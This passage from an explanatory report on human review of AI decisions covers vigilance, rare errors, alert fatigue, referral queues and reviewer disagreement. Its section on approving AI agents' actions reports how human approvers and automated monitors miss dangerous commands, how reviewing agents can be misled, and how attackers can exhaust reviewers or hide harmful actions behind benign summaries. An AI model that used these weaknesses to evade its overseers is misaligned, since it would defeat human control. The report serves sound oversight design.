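Load can also reduce accuracy. Psychologists have mostly studied this as a loss of vigilance, the ability to stay alert for occasional signals. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace the research to experiments that Mackworth published in 1948, in which people detected fewer brief signals after the first half hour. A half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. In a later experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes also helped considerably.

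The decline in vigilance depends on the task. *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection* reports that it usually begins within 20 to 35 minutes, and earlier for harder tasks. In *Vigilance decrement and mind-wandering in sustained attention tasks*, people had to hold back a response when an occasional signal appeared. Their accuracy fell from 59% to 50% over four blocks of a demanding version of the task but stayed near 65% in an easier one.

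Evidence from real workplaces is scarce and mixed. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* reports that only four of 608 indexed studies of the vigilance decrement took place in real work. In one, performance declined after 30 minutes among radar operators looking for submarines and after 45 minutes among those looking for aircraft. Another found no decline among 16 radar operators.

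Changes in reviewers' decisions over a session are easy to misread, as breast screening shows. *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, 2012) examined four years of records from seven readers, covering more than 170,000 cases. The readers' recall rate (how often they called women back for more tests) was 2.3% higher in the first ten cases after a break than in the next ten. The drop could mean that tired readers missed cancers, or that readers raised fewer false alarms once they had settled in. A much larger 2024 analysis, of 360 experts reading the mammograms of more than a million women, supports the second explanation. As sessions went on, false alarms fell and the share of cancers detected did not change significantly.

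Claims reviewers are probably more like mammogram readers than like people watching a dial, because they work through one case at a time at their own pace. The insurer therefore has no good reason to adopt a half-hour limit based on laboratory studies. It should compare its reviewers' accuracy early and late in their sessions.

### Missed errors when errors are rare

People also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Wolfe and colleagues first measured this in 2005. People in their study missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, and 30% when 1% did. Later studies found the same effect with baggage images, mammograms, skin lesions and driving hazards, and among trained radiologists and airport screeners.

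One explanation for why people miss rare targets is that they stop searching sooner when they expect to find nothing. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes most misses to drifting attention, based on an experiment with 60 people.

In the insurer's low band, 30% of the recommendations are wrong. Errors would make up 17% of the queue if the insurer added the middle band, and under 6% if reviewers checked every claim. Reviewers' overall accuracy could rise as the queue filled with correct recommendations, even while they missed a larger share of the errors. The same can happen when a person must sign off on every output of a system that keeps improving.

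*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists experiments in which several obvious remedies failed to eliminate the effect: making people wait before answering, splitting the display into two parts, and showing people which areas they had not yet looked at. Results for using two searchers are mixed.

Adding cases with known targets worked better. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in 10% of the displays. Students found more of these Ts when the researchers added 50 displays, half or all of which contained a T, and showed the answer after each added display. False alarms stayed rare. Further experiments suggested that the added displays worked by making targets seem more common and helped mainly with targets that resembled the added ones. If this carries over to claims, seeded cases with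 misread dates would do little to help reviewers notice forged invoices, so an insurer should seed several kinds of error.

### Ignored alerts and rushed reviews

Hospital software has long interrupted clinicians with warnings, most of which turn out to be unimportant. Clinicians come to dismiss these warnings, a problem known as alert fatigue. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review, found mostly negative effects in 30 of 48 studies of alerts from patient monitors, and positive effects in 14. Some staff ignored alarms that could have indicated a deteriorating patient, and some switched alarms off.

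The number of alerts seems to matter, though some of the evidence is weak. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a study in UK hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift overrode more of them than nurses who received fewer than 10. The study relied partly on the nurses' own reports, and because it covered only one point in time, busier wards or sicker patients might explain the difference.

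Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, used the electronic records of 112 primary care clinicians to test whether clinicians ignore alerts because they are overloaded or because they grow used to an alert and stop noticing it. The results fitted overload better. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder in the same visit, and also less likely as more of the reminders were repeats for the same patient. The total amount of work made no clear difference, and responses to newly introduced reminders did not decline over time.

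This suggests that an insurer should be as careful about repetition as about volume. If its system refers a claim again every time the customer uploads another photograph, reviewers will learn that most referrals contain nothing new. It would be better to combine the photographs into one referral and show the reviewer what has changed.

A growing backlog also pressures reviewers to work faster. Sokolovskaya and colleagues (2015) had five radiologists read some CT scans at their normal speed and others at twice that speed. The rate of major errors rose from 10% to 26.6% at the faster speed. This was a small pilot study, but the increase is large enough to worry a manager who plans to clear a backlog by raising hourly targets. If the insurer halved its review time to five minutes and accuracy fell from 92% to 80%, each low-band claim would cost $46 ($6 for the review and $40 in expected errors),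 up from $28.

### The judges and their meal breaks

The best-known evidence that people decide differently as they tire comes from Israeli parole boards. *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed 1,112 rulings by eight judges who took two meal breaks a day. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favour fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after the break.

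Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) objected that the cases did not come in random order. The boards tried to finish all the prisoners from one prison before taking a break, and prisoners without a lawyer, who succeed less often, usually came last. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained after they controlled for legal representation. Glöckner (2016) then used simulations to show that scheduling could produce much of the drop without any fatigue. Favourable rulings take longer, so a judge who wants to stop on time will avoid starting a case that looks likely to end favourably.

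A fall from 65% to nearly zero is also implausibly large. If hunger or tiredness had that much effect on experienced professionals, it would be obvious in every court and hospital. The study is a poor basis for setting reviewers' hours.

Other research on decision fatigue, the idea that making many decisions lowers their quality, has similar weaknesses. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* cites studies in which doctors prescribed more antibiotics later in a shift and more opioids for back pain by the end of the day. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* includes an analysis of 605,835 earnings forecasts, in which financial analysts were less accurate on days when they issued more forecasts. But evening patients may differ from morning patients, and analysts issue many forecasts on days when a lot is happening.

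*No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) points out that most studies supporting decision fatigue looked back at existing records without registering their predictions in advance. Its own test used medical judgments at a national telephone advice service and found no evidence of decision fatigue. Rare errors, repeated alerts and rushed reviews are therefore stronger reasons to limit workload than the number of decisions a reviewer has already made that day.

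### Approving AI agents' actions

Approval requests from AI agents combine most of these problems. They are frequent and repetitive, few are dangerous, and they interrupt people doing other work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes the result as approval fatigue, in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that prolonged oversight of agents weakens the abilities it depends on, such as critical judgment and awareness of what the agent is doing. They also warn of a feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train on them, a tired user who accepts any fluent plan teaches the agent to produce plans that are easy to skim.

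They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent's user has to follow a plan with many steps and authorise actions as it unfolds. The difference is real, but much of their evidence for lasting harm comes from users' own accounts and from other kinds of automation. There is much better evidence that people approve requests carelessly.

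Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's requests to carry out an action. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. Most of the requested actions are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, replacing one request partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check that uses an AI model to judge each action blocked 89% of the same commands.

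The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic was making the case for a product change. But low stakes alone can't easily explain why the rate fell from an already poor 17% to 5%, because the stakes were the same throughout the session.

OpenAI has made a similar change to its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 720 of which would have interrupted the user under manual approval. A separate AI agent reviewed those 720 instead and rejected seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the seven and stopped to ask the user about the other three. Reviewing 720 requests at ten seconds each would take a person two hours, while spending ten minutes on each of the three would take half an hour.

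Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, has criticised human approval more generally. In an interview reported in The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*, he said that people who repeatedly approve agents' actions start well but soon do a poor job, and compared them to nurses who stop responding to alarms after weeks of false ones. In Amazon's alternative, whoever deploys an agent stays responsible for what it does. Each agent has its own identity in the activity logs, fixed rules prohibit destructive actions, and other policies limit the agent's permissions to what the task requires. Brandwine argued from experience and offered no measurements, but his argument fits Anthropic's results.

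### The case for keeping approvals

Holding someone responsible afterwards doesn't restore a deleted database, and Amazon itself still uses human approval. AWS, its cloud computing business, advises customers to route some agent actions to a person and not to allow permanent permission for higher-risk operations. It also advises against approving all future operations of one type in advance, because then no person oversees any of them. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* describes an incident at Amazon involving advice that an AI agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon lost orders, and then added reviews by senior engineers for changes made with AI.

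Automated checks also make mistakes. Willison, a software developer who agrees that constant confirmation doesn't work, points out that Anthropic's check still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the check missed 17%. Anthropic recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to live systems. Trębacz and colleagues found ways to mislead OpenAI's reviewing agent, and warn that the agent isn't a defence against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

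In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check missed 116 dangerous commands, of which the testers had rejected six. Having the same testers review the commands that the check allowed would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. For human review to add much, reviewers would need fewer requests and more time for each one.

The kind of question also matters. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of requests for single actions but 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Users may have more reasons to disagree with a plan, but the higher figure shows that many of them read it. A plan describes the purpose of the work, which the user knows best, while judging a single command may require technical knowledge that the user lacks.

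*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft favours sending only higher-impact or uncertain actions to people. It also reports that Google DeepMind anticipates attackers who wear reviewers down with requests or disguise a harmful action with a harmless-looking summary. Limiting how many requests an agent can make would help against the first attack. To catch the second, reviewers need to see the command itself.

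A software team could use an automated check to screen most of an agent's actions, and require a person to approve the plan and the few irreversible steps.

### Referral methods that take capacity into account

The basic referral rule assumes that a reviewer is always available. When more cases qualify for review than reviewers can handle, the system has to choose among them.

The simplest method is a fixed daily limit on referrals, based on how many claims reviewers can handle. Within that limit, the insurer refers the claims where review would help most, which are not necessarily those with the lowest confidence. Suppose the system is 55% likely to be right about one claim and a reviewer is 60% likely, while the figures for another claim are 75% and 95%. The system is less confident about the first claim, but the second should go to the reviewer because review would raise the chance of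 a correct decision by 20 percentage points instead of 5.

Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, extend this to several people and AI models, each of which should receive a set share of the cases. They prove that the best policy assigns each case to the person or model with the highest expected accuracy on it, after subtracting a fixed amount for each person or model. This amount, called a "shadow price", is high for someone whose time is in demand.

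Nobody knows in advance how much to deduct from each person's or model's expected accuracy to keep their workload at the intended share, so the method estimates the deduction with a counter for each one. For a senior adjuster who should get 10% of claims, the counter rises by 0.9 whenever the adjuster receives a claim and falls by 0.1 whenever someone else does, but never below zero. The higher the counter, the larger the deduction. Wu and colleagues tested the method on simulated agents, AI models and existing human annotations, and it did better than random assignment with the same shares. But it controls shares only over the long run, so the adjuster could still receive too many claims in a single afternoon.

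Alves and colleagues (2024) limit the number of cases each reviewer receives. Their method estimates how likely each person is to make an error on each case, then finds the assignment with the lowest total expected loss from errors that keeps everyone within their limit. This prevents the best reviewers from using up their limits on cases that anyone could decide. They tested the method on fraud detection with simulated analysts.

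Neither approach accounts for the current length of the queue. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) adds a cost for each waiting case. Its rule refers a case only if the expected cost of the AI's errors exceeds the cost of the review plus the cost of the extra waiting the referral causes, now and later. The confidence threshold therefore changes with the backlog.

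Each referred claim delays those behind it, and this added delay can be much longer than the claim's own wait. In the one-reviewer model at 80% use, an additional claim waits 40 minutes on average and adds 200 minutes to the waits of other claims. At 95% use, it waits 190 minutes and adds 3,800. If an hour's delay costs the insurer $1 a claim, the combined waiting costs $4 at 80% use and about $66 at 95%. Referring a low-band claim saves $32 on average, so it is worthwhile at 80% use but not at 95%.

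The system also has to estimate how accurate the AI is at each confidence level, but it gets data only from the cases it refers, once an expert has answered. If a few early results push the estimate too high, the system stops referring cases at that level and never gets the data to correct it. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a cautiously low estimate until enough answers have come in. They tested the method on mathematics and medical exam questions. Taking the queue into account made no difference when the experts could keep up, but it was essential for keeping costs low when cases piled up.

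The experts in this model are always right, however long they have been working. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. Its system decides whether to refer a case to a person based on the case itself and how many cases that person has already handled in the session. It also keeps the total number of referrals between a minimum and a maximum.

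The reviewers in this study are also simulated. In one example, accuracy starts at 90%, rises to 100% as the person warms up and then falls towards 70%. The system outperformed earlier methods that assume constant accuracy. This isn't surprising, because the simulated people tire in the way the system assumes, but it also coped with fatigue patterns it had not seen in training. The simulated people make mistakes equally often on easy and hard cases and don't recover until the next session, so the results can't show when a real reviewer should take a break. The field evidence from breast screening is another reason for caution, because those readers did not get worse at finding cancers over a session.

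An insurer could start with a daily review budget, a limit for each reviewer and a referral threshold that falls as the queue grows. It can leave out fatigue-aware referral until its records show that reviewers' accuracy declines.

### Comparing the remedies

Cutting unnecessary referrals is the best first step because it doesn't depend on reviewers staying alert. For example, the system can ask the customer for a clean copy of a smudged invoice before referring the claim. If this and similar changes removed 150 of the insurer's 1,000 weekly referrals, its six reviewers would be busy 79% of the time, and the average wait would fall from 18 minutes to about 4.

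Extra staff have a similar effect but cost more. At $72 an hour, a seventh reviewer would cost the insurer $2,160 a week. When one of the six reviewers is away for a week, 100 claims go unreviewed and the additional errors cost $4,400. Hiring a seventh reviewer would therefore pay for itself if somebody is away about every other week, which is likely in a team of that size given holidays and training.

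Breaks have the best experimental support of the scheduling remedies, but like limits on shift length, they reduce reviewing capacity. Adding five minutes of break per hour would cut the team's 180 review hours to 165, fewer than the 167 it needs. Unless the team had fewer referrals or more staff, the queue would grow and reviewers would be under pressure to hurry.

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating people between tasks, or between work with and without AI, and reviewing related actions in batches. They did not test either measure. Rotation could preserve the ability to work without AI as well as attention, but it requires reviewers qualified for more than one kind of case.

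Batching by type lets a reviewer look up a rule once and apply it to twenty similar claims. It could also encourage reviewers to answer without thinking, and one who misunderstands the rule may get all twenty wrong. The insurer could try batches in alternate weeks and compare accuracy and speed. For an AI agent, a batch might be all the file changes for one feature, which a programmer can judge better together than one at a time. Batching isn't suitable for actions that take effect immediately and can't be undone.

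For content moderators, the content itself can matter as much as the number of cases. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by US moderators who said that the job had damaged their mental health. Such harm can also lower the quality of review if experienced people leave or if those who stay look away from the material they have to judge. Rotation can limit how much disturbing material each person sees, and changing how the material appears may help too. Karunakaran and Ramakrishan (2019) tested this with working moderators and found that greyscale images reduced the emotional impact, while complete blurring made the work difficult.

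Every queue also needs a rule for when it is full. In Saketos and colleagues' model, the AI's answer then stands. This is the worst choice for the insurer's low-band refusals, because 30% of low-band recommendations are wrong and a customer could lose a valid claim just because the office was busy. Holding every claim until a reviewer is free avoids unreviewed refusals, but the delay harms a family that needs emergency accommodation.

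The default should therefore depend on which mistake is easier to correct. When the queue is full, the insurer could pay small claims, hold large ones and tell the customers why, and send urgent ones to a senior adjuster. It should never refuse a claim by default. Automatic payments need a cap and random checks afterwards, or fraudsters will learn to file claims after a storm. For an AI agent, the safe default is usually to postpone the action until someone can review it and continue with other work in the meantime.

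## Settling disagreements between reviewers

Two qualified reviewers can give different answers on the same case. If the insurer had two people independently review each of its 1,000 low-band claims, and each was right on 92% and their mistakes were unrelated, they would disagree on about 147 a week. The insurer has to decide those claims and also find out why its reviewers disagree, because a mistake, a vague rule and a difference of values need different remedies.

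### Why qualified people disagree

Missing information can cause more disagreement than hard questions do. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 29,511 cases in which at least two physicians had judged whether an AI model's reply met a criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of them. Among the cases where physicians had separately classified the uncertainty in the user's question, the disagreement rate was 13.2% when there was no uncertainty, 13.4% when medical knowledge itself was unsettled, and 28.0% when the question lacked context or had ambiguous wording.

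These categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and differences in how harshly reviewers graded explained little of the rest. Some of it may come from individual reviewers being inconsistent. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who saw the same borderline breast biopsy twice agreed with their own first reading only 53% of the time.

Psychiatrists disagreed more systematically. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI replies about mental health on eight five-point scales, after a 90-minute session to align their standards. Only about 27% of the variation in ratings reflected differences between the replies. On the scale for how well a reply acknowledged the AI's limits, one psychiatrist gave a 2 in 163 of the 170 cases where one colleague gave a 4. The stricter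 psychiatrist wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI, while the other accepted a suggestion to seek professional help.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that these differences are principled and that better measurement won't remove them. This is only partly convincing. The psychiatrists do hold different views of what an AI should do, but the scale evidently allowed for both. If a developer decided whether the reminder was compulsory, the ratings would probably be more consistent even if the psychiatrists still disagreed.

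The insurer can find the cause of a dispute by asking each reviewer separately which evidence and clause they relied on. If one of them misread the invoice, the dispute came from a mistake. If both have the facts right but interpret "sudden" differently, the rule is vague. If they agree that the rule leaves them discretion and still decide differently, as with the bereaved customer's late claim, they probably differ in values. The insurer can check this by putting the claim back in the queue a few weeks later, because a reviewer who reverses their own answer was probably not acting on principle.

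### Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

Two reviewers who both pay most claims will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two reviewers each reject 20 of the same 100 claims and agree on 84. If they had decided at random at those rates, both would have rejected 4% of the claims (0.2 × 0.2) and both would have paid 64% (0.8 × 0.8), so chance agreement is 68%. Kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or 0.5, which means their agreement was halfway between chance and perfect. They agreed on only 12 rejections, and each rejected 8 claims that the other would have paid.

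Kappa also depends on how common each answer is. If each reviewer had rejected 50 claims and they still agreed on 84, kappa would be 0.68. When almost every answer is the same, kappa can be near zero despite near-perfect agreement. One item in *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist* had 97% agreement but a kappa of 0.027. It is therefore best to report kappa with the raw counts.

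Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of reviewers, with missing answers, and with scales on which a 4 is closer to a 5 than to a 1. For the two claims reviewers, alpha is about 0.5. A negative alpha, such as the psychiatrists' −0.203 on the scale about the AI's limits, means that reviewers disagree more than chance would predict. By Krippendorff's rule of thumb, data with an alpha below 0.67 are too unreliable to draw conclusions from.

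### Agreement is not accuracy

Two reviewers who misread a smudged 7 in the same way will agree. Kappa and alpha cannot detect this error because they compare reviewers only with each other.

Showing reviewers the same AI output can raise agreement without making anyone more accurate. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had five crowd workers label each quotation from a set of community conversations. When the workers had no AI help, only 8% of the labels GPT-4 had suggested were chosen by all five. When the screen highlighted GPT-4's suggestions in advance, 38% were chosen by all five.

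The researchers then used the workers' majority labels to grade GPT-4. Its F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, was 0.47 against labels from unaided workers and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions as text. An insurer that grades its system against reviewers who saw the system's output could similarly overestimate its performance. Specialists might defer less than crowd workers, and this task often had several plausible answers.

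### Majority votes and shared errors

Suppose three reviewers are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated. All three are right on 51.2% of claims (0.8³), and exactly two are right on 38.4% (3 × 0.8² × 0.2). The majority is therefore right on 89.6%.

Now suppose they all see the same AI output, and on some claims it misleads all of them. Each is still right on 80% of claims overall:

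| Claims on which the output misleads everyone | Majority of three right | Majority of five right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89.6% | 94.2% |
| 10% | 86.9% | 89.0% |
| 15% | 84.2% | 84.8% |
| 20% | 80.0% | 80.0% |

If the output misleads every reviewer on 10% of claims, the majority can't be right on more than 90% of claims, however many reviewers there are. According to *Odds Law* (2026), n voters whose votes have a correlation of γ are equivalent to n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)γ) independent voters. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are equivalent to about ten independent ones.

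Shared AI output doesn't always make mistakes more alike, however. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and Trainer?*, had medical trainees classify 30 lung scans, and calculated how majority votes of three would have done:

| Trainees | One trainee right | Majority of three right | Majority if mistakes were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% |
| With AI during the task | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% |

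Without AI, everyone tended to misread the same scans. The AI was right on 25 of the 30 scans and probably corrected some of those shared mistakes. When it was wrong, the trainees rejected its answer about two thirds of the time, but showing all reviewers the same AI output is more dangerous when they can't recognise its errors.

A simple majority may also be the wrong threshold. With three independent reviewers who are each right 80% of the time, a majority wrongly refuses 10.4% of valid claims. Requiring all three to agree on a refusal cuts that to 0.8%, but the insurer then pays 48.8% of invalid claims instead of 10.4%. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, studied 174,384 votes by 28 language models on yes-or-no questions. Thresholds that accounted for the loss from each type of error and for the models' shared errors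 reduced losses by 15.7% compared with majority voting.

### Choosing a procedure

The simplest procedure is a second independent review, as in standard mammogram reading, with someone else deciding the disagreements. For the insurer's 1,000 low-band claims, assume that reviewers' mistakes are unrelated and that a senior adjuster is again right 99.5% of the time for $150 a claim:

| Procedure | Errors left | Weekly cost, $200 an error | Weekly cost, $1,000 an error |
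|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 80 | $28,000 | $92,000 |
| Two reviewers, with a third deciding disagreements | 18 | $29,400 | $43,900 |
| Two reviewers, with a senior adjuster deciding disagreements | 7 | $47,500 | $53,200 |

A second review doesn't quite pay for itself if each error costs $200, but it clearly does at $1,000. At that higher figure, an ordinary third reviewer is also cheaper overall than a senior adjuster. The case for a second review would be weaker if the reviewers made the same errors.

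A third reviewer only breaks the tie, but an adjudicator can also determine whether the rule settles the case. In *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a test of content moderation, adjudicators identified the relevant evidence, then checked which rules applied, then worked out the result. They ignored the vote count and removed cases that the policy didn't settle. An insurer can't remove a customer's claim in this way, but its adjudicator can decide the claim and report the clause as unclear. Adjudicators should read the primary evidence before seeing the reviewers' answers, so that they don't anchor on either one.

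Adjudicators' decisions also help find faults in earlier stages of review. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) examined 4.3 million moderation actions in 24 Reddit communities, most of them political or controversial. About one in seven actions belonged to a case on which moderators had disagreed, and almost half of those actions were in cases involving a bot. Where a bot acted first and a person last, 93% of the cases were removals that a person directly reversed, and a filter that errs so consistently in one direction needs adjusting.

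Human moderators who reversed another moderator's decision had on average 51 days more experience than that moderator. Alipour and colleagues interpret this as experts correcting less experienced colleagues. But 51 days is a small difference, and the logs record only whose decision stood, not whether it was right.

Discussion takes more time but can improve the rules. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two people labelling a random set of social media posts disagreed on 31. They settled 21 by discussion, refining their rules as they did so, and a third person decided the other 10. For the remaining posts, they sent all 283 disagreements straight to the third person. This order is sensible for any new task, because early discussions are the most likely to expose gaps in the rules.

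Discussion can reduce disagreement without eliminating it. When Chen and Zhang used it on the most disputed tenth of items, disagreement fell by 22.2% for word pairs and 11.2% for online comments. Reviewers may give in to whoever is more senior or confident, so each should record an independent answer before the discussion.

### Weighting reviewers by accuracy

A majority vote counts a careless reviewer as much as a careful one. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates the right answers and each reviewer's accuracy together, without any known answers to start from. As *DAiSEE* (2016) describes it, the method has four steps, which for the insurer would be:

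1. Estimate the right answer to each claim, for example by majority vote.
2. Compare each reviewer's answers with these estimates to find how often they pay valid claims and refuse invalid ones.
3. Recalculate the most likely answer to each claim, giving more weight to reviewers with lower error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

Suppose half of all claims are valid and, by the estimates from step 2, reviewers A and B are each right 60% of the time and C 95%. A and B would refuse a claim that C would pay. If the claim is valid, the probability of these three answers is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.95, or 0.152. If it is invalid, the probability is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.05, or 0.018. The claim is therefore 89% likely to be valid (0.152 ÷ 0.170), so C's answer outweighs the other two.

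The method assumes that reviewers' mistakes are unrelated. If A and B have both learned to refuse every slow leak, their agreement will raise their estimated accuracy and lower C's. Cases with known answers help prevent this. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used 400 human-labelled examples to set the starting estimates, and the insurer could use its seeded cases. The method also needs several people to review many of the same claims. It assumes that each claim has one right answer, so a reviewer with a minority view on a question of values will look unreliable.

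### How AI judges compare with experts

AI judges often agree with experts roughly as closely as experts agree with each other. In *PRBench* (2025), pairs of experts grading answers to 101 professional tasks had a kappa of 0.589, and three AI judges had kappas of 0.535 to 0.605 with the experts. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) found that adding an AI judge to a group of clinicians changed the group's reliability by only 0.01.

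AI judges also tend to disagree on the same cases as people. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) classified texts from 14 political science studies and had 13 language models do the same. On the seven tasks where the three researchers agreed most, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except the oldest had an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. The researchers had not practised together or discussed hard cases, so a trained team would probably have agreed more.

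Matching experts who often disagree with each other is a weak test of a judge, and raw agreement can make a useless judge look good. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), the experts' median rating for fluency was 5 out of 5 on 86% of the summaries. A judge that always answered 5 would match that median 86% of the time, while the two real AI judges matched it 13% and 25% of the time. But the real judges' scores before rounding contained some information about which summaries the experts preferred.

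Using more AI judges doesn't make up for the lack of a good one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models got a question wrong, an average of 87% of them chose the same wrong option.

### One answer or the spread of judgments

The insurer has to either pay a claim or refuse it, so each dispute between reviewers needs one decision. A single decision also gives the customer something definite to appeal against. When reviewers disagree about a fact, such as the date on an invoice, only one answer is right.

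The case for keeping every judgment is stronger when developers use the data to train or test models. A majority label makes a 3–2 split look the same as a unanimous vote, and *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that this teaches models false confidence. Averaging turns the two psychiatrists' ratings of 4 and 2 into a 3, which may seem wrong to both of them.

Some evidence suggests that models learn more from the full spread of reviewers' labels than from the majority label alone. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) trained models to find arguments with unstated parts. A model trained on the spread of labels found 70.6% of the implicit cases, compared with 60.8% for one trained on majority labels. The two models also had different training objectives, so the labels may not explain the whole gain.

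Moderators have another reason to keep individual votes. Yadav warns that a model can be most confident on the posts that divide people, such as satire and reclaimed slurs, so referring posts when the model's confidence is low can miss them. Yadav recommends testing any referral signal against human disagreement, which requires keeping the individual votes.

But a spread of judgments can also include mistakes. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates differences in what people believe the right label is from errors in expressing that belief consistently. The insurer should therefore correct misread dates before treating the remaining disagreements as differences of opinion.

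A review team can store both the final decision and each reviewer's answer, and report accuracy as a range when some items have no clearly right answer. Nakamura and colleagues propose such bounds for research data. If the system is right on 850 of 1,000 test claims and wrong on 50, and the other 100 have more than one defensible answer, its accuracy is between 85% and 95%.

### Turning settled cases into rules

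Clearer instructions can reduce disagreement. When Nakamura and colleagues identified texts about an adversary's domestic politics, their agreement was low, with an alpha of about 0.27. They then wrote clearer definitions, explicit rules on what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases. When they classified the same texts again, alpha rose to about 0.64. This may be partly because they had written the new rules and seen the texts before. But most of the recent models also agreed more with the researchers under the new instructions, which suggests that the wording helped. Two of the weaker models did worse with the longer instructions.

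The researchers recommend testing draft rules on a small random sample, then having several models apply them to more cases and reviewing the ones where the models disagree. This helps reviewers find the cases people are likely to dispute. On the tasks where people agreed most, models disagreed about three times as much on texts that split the researchers as on texts they agreed about. The researchers advise refining the rules until clearer wording no longer settles disputes.

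Suppose 60 of the insurer's 1,000 weekly referrals depend on the word "sudden", and its adjudicators have repeatedly treated short leaks as covered. The insurer could write, "A leak that lasted less than a week counts as sudden, unless the customer knew about it and did nothing." It would add an example of a leak that counts and one that doesn't, then test the rule on past disputes with reviewers who don't know the outcomes. If the system can then settle 40 of the 60 claims reliably, the insurer can take those off its list of disputed cases, saving $480 and nearly seven hours of review a week.

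A rule that is easy to apply can still be wrong. If reviewers treated every unclear leak as gradual, they would agree closely with each other but wrongly refuse many claims. The policy the customer bought also limits what internal guidance can do, and courts in many countries interpret ambiguous insurance terms in the customer's favour. Lawyers should therefore check a new rule before reviewers or the system apply it.

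Voting is a poor way for reviewers to settle differences of values. If they disagree about whether to accept late claims from bereaved customers, for example, the decision belongs to the manager responsible for the policy, who can set a fixed extension and tell customers about it. Reviewers would then need to check only the dates and the reason for the delay.

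## Recording reasons and assigning responsibility

When two reviewers disagree or a customer appeals, someone has to find out what each reviewer looked at and why they made their decision. Few reviewers can remember one claim among hundreds, so the insurer needs a record. A good record also helps establish who could have prevented a mistake and should therefore answer for it.

### What a useful record contains

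For the laptop claim, the record might look like this:

| Item | Entry | What it helps someone find out |
|---|---|---|
| AI output and version | Refuse, 70% confidence, invoice date read as 11 March, version 4.2 | Whether one version of the system keeps making the same error |
| Evidence opened | Invoice, photograph, customer's statement | Whether the reviewer went to the primary evidence |
| First judgment and time | Pay, 10:09, before the output appeared | Whether the output changed the reviewer's mind |
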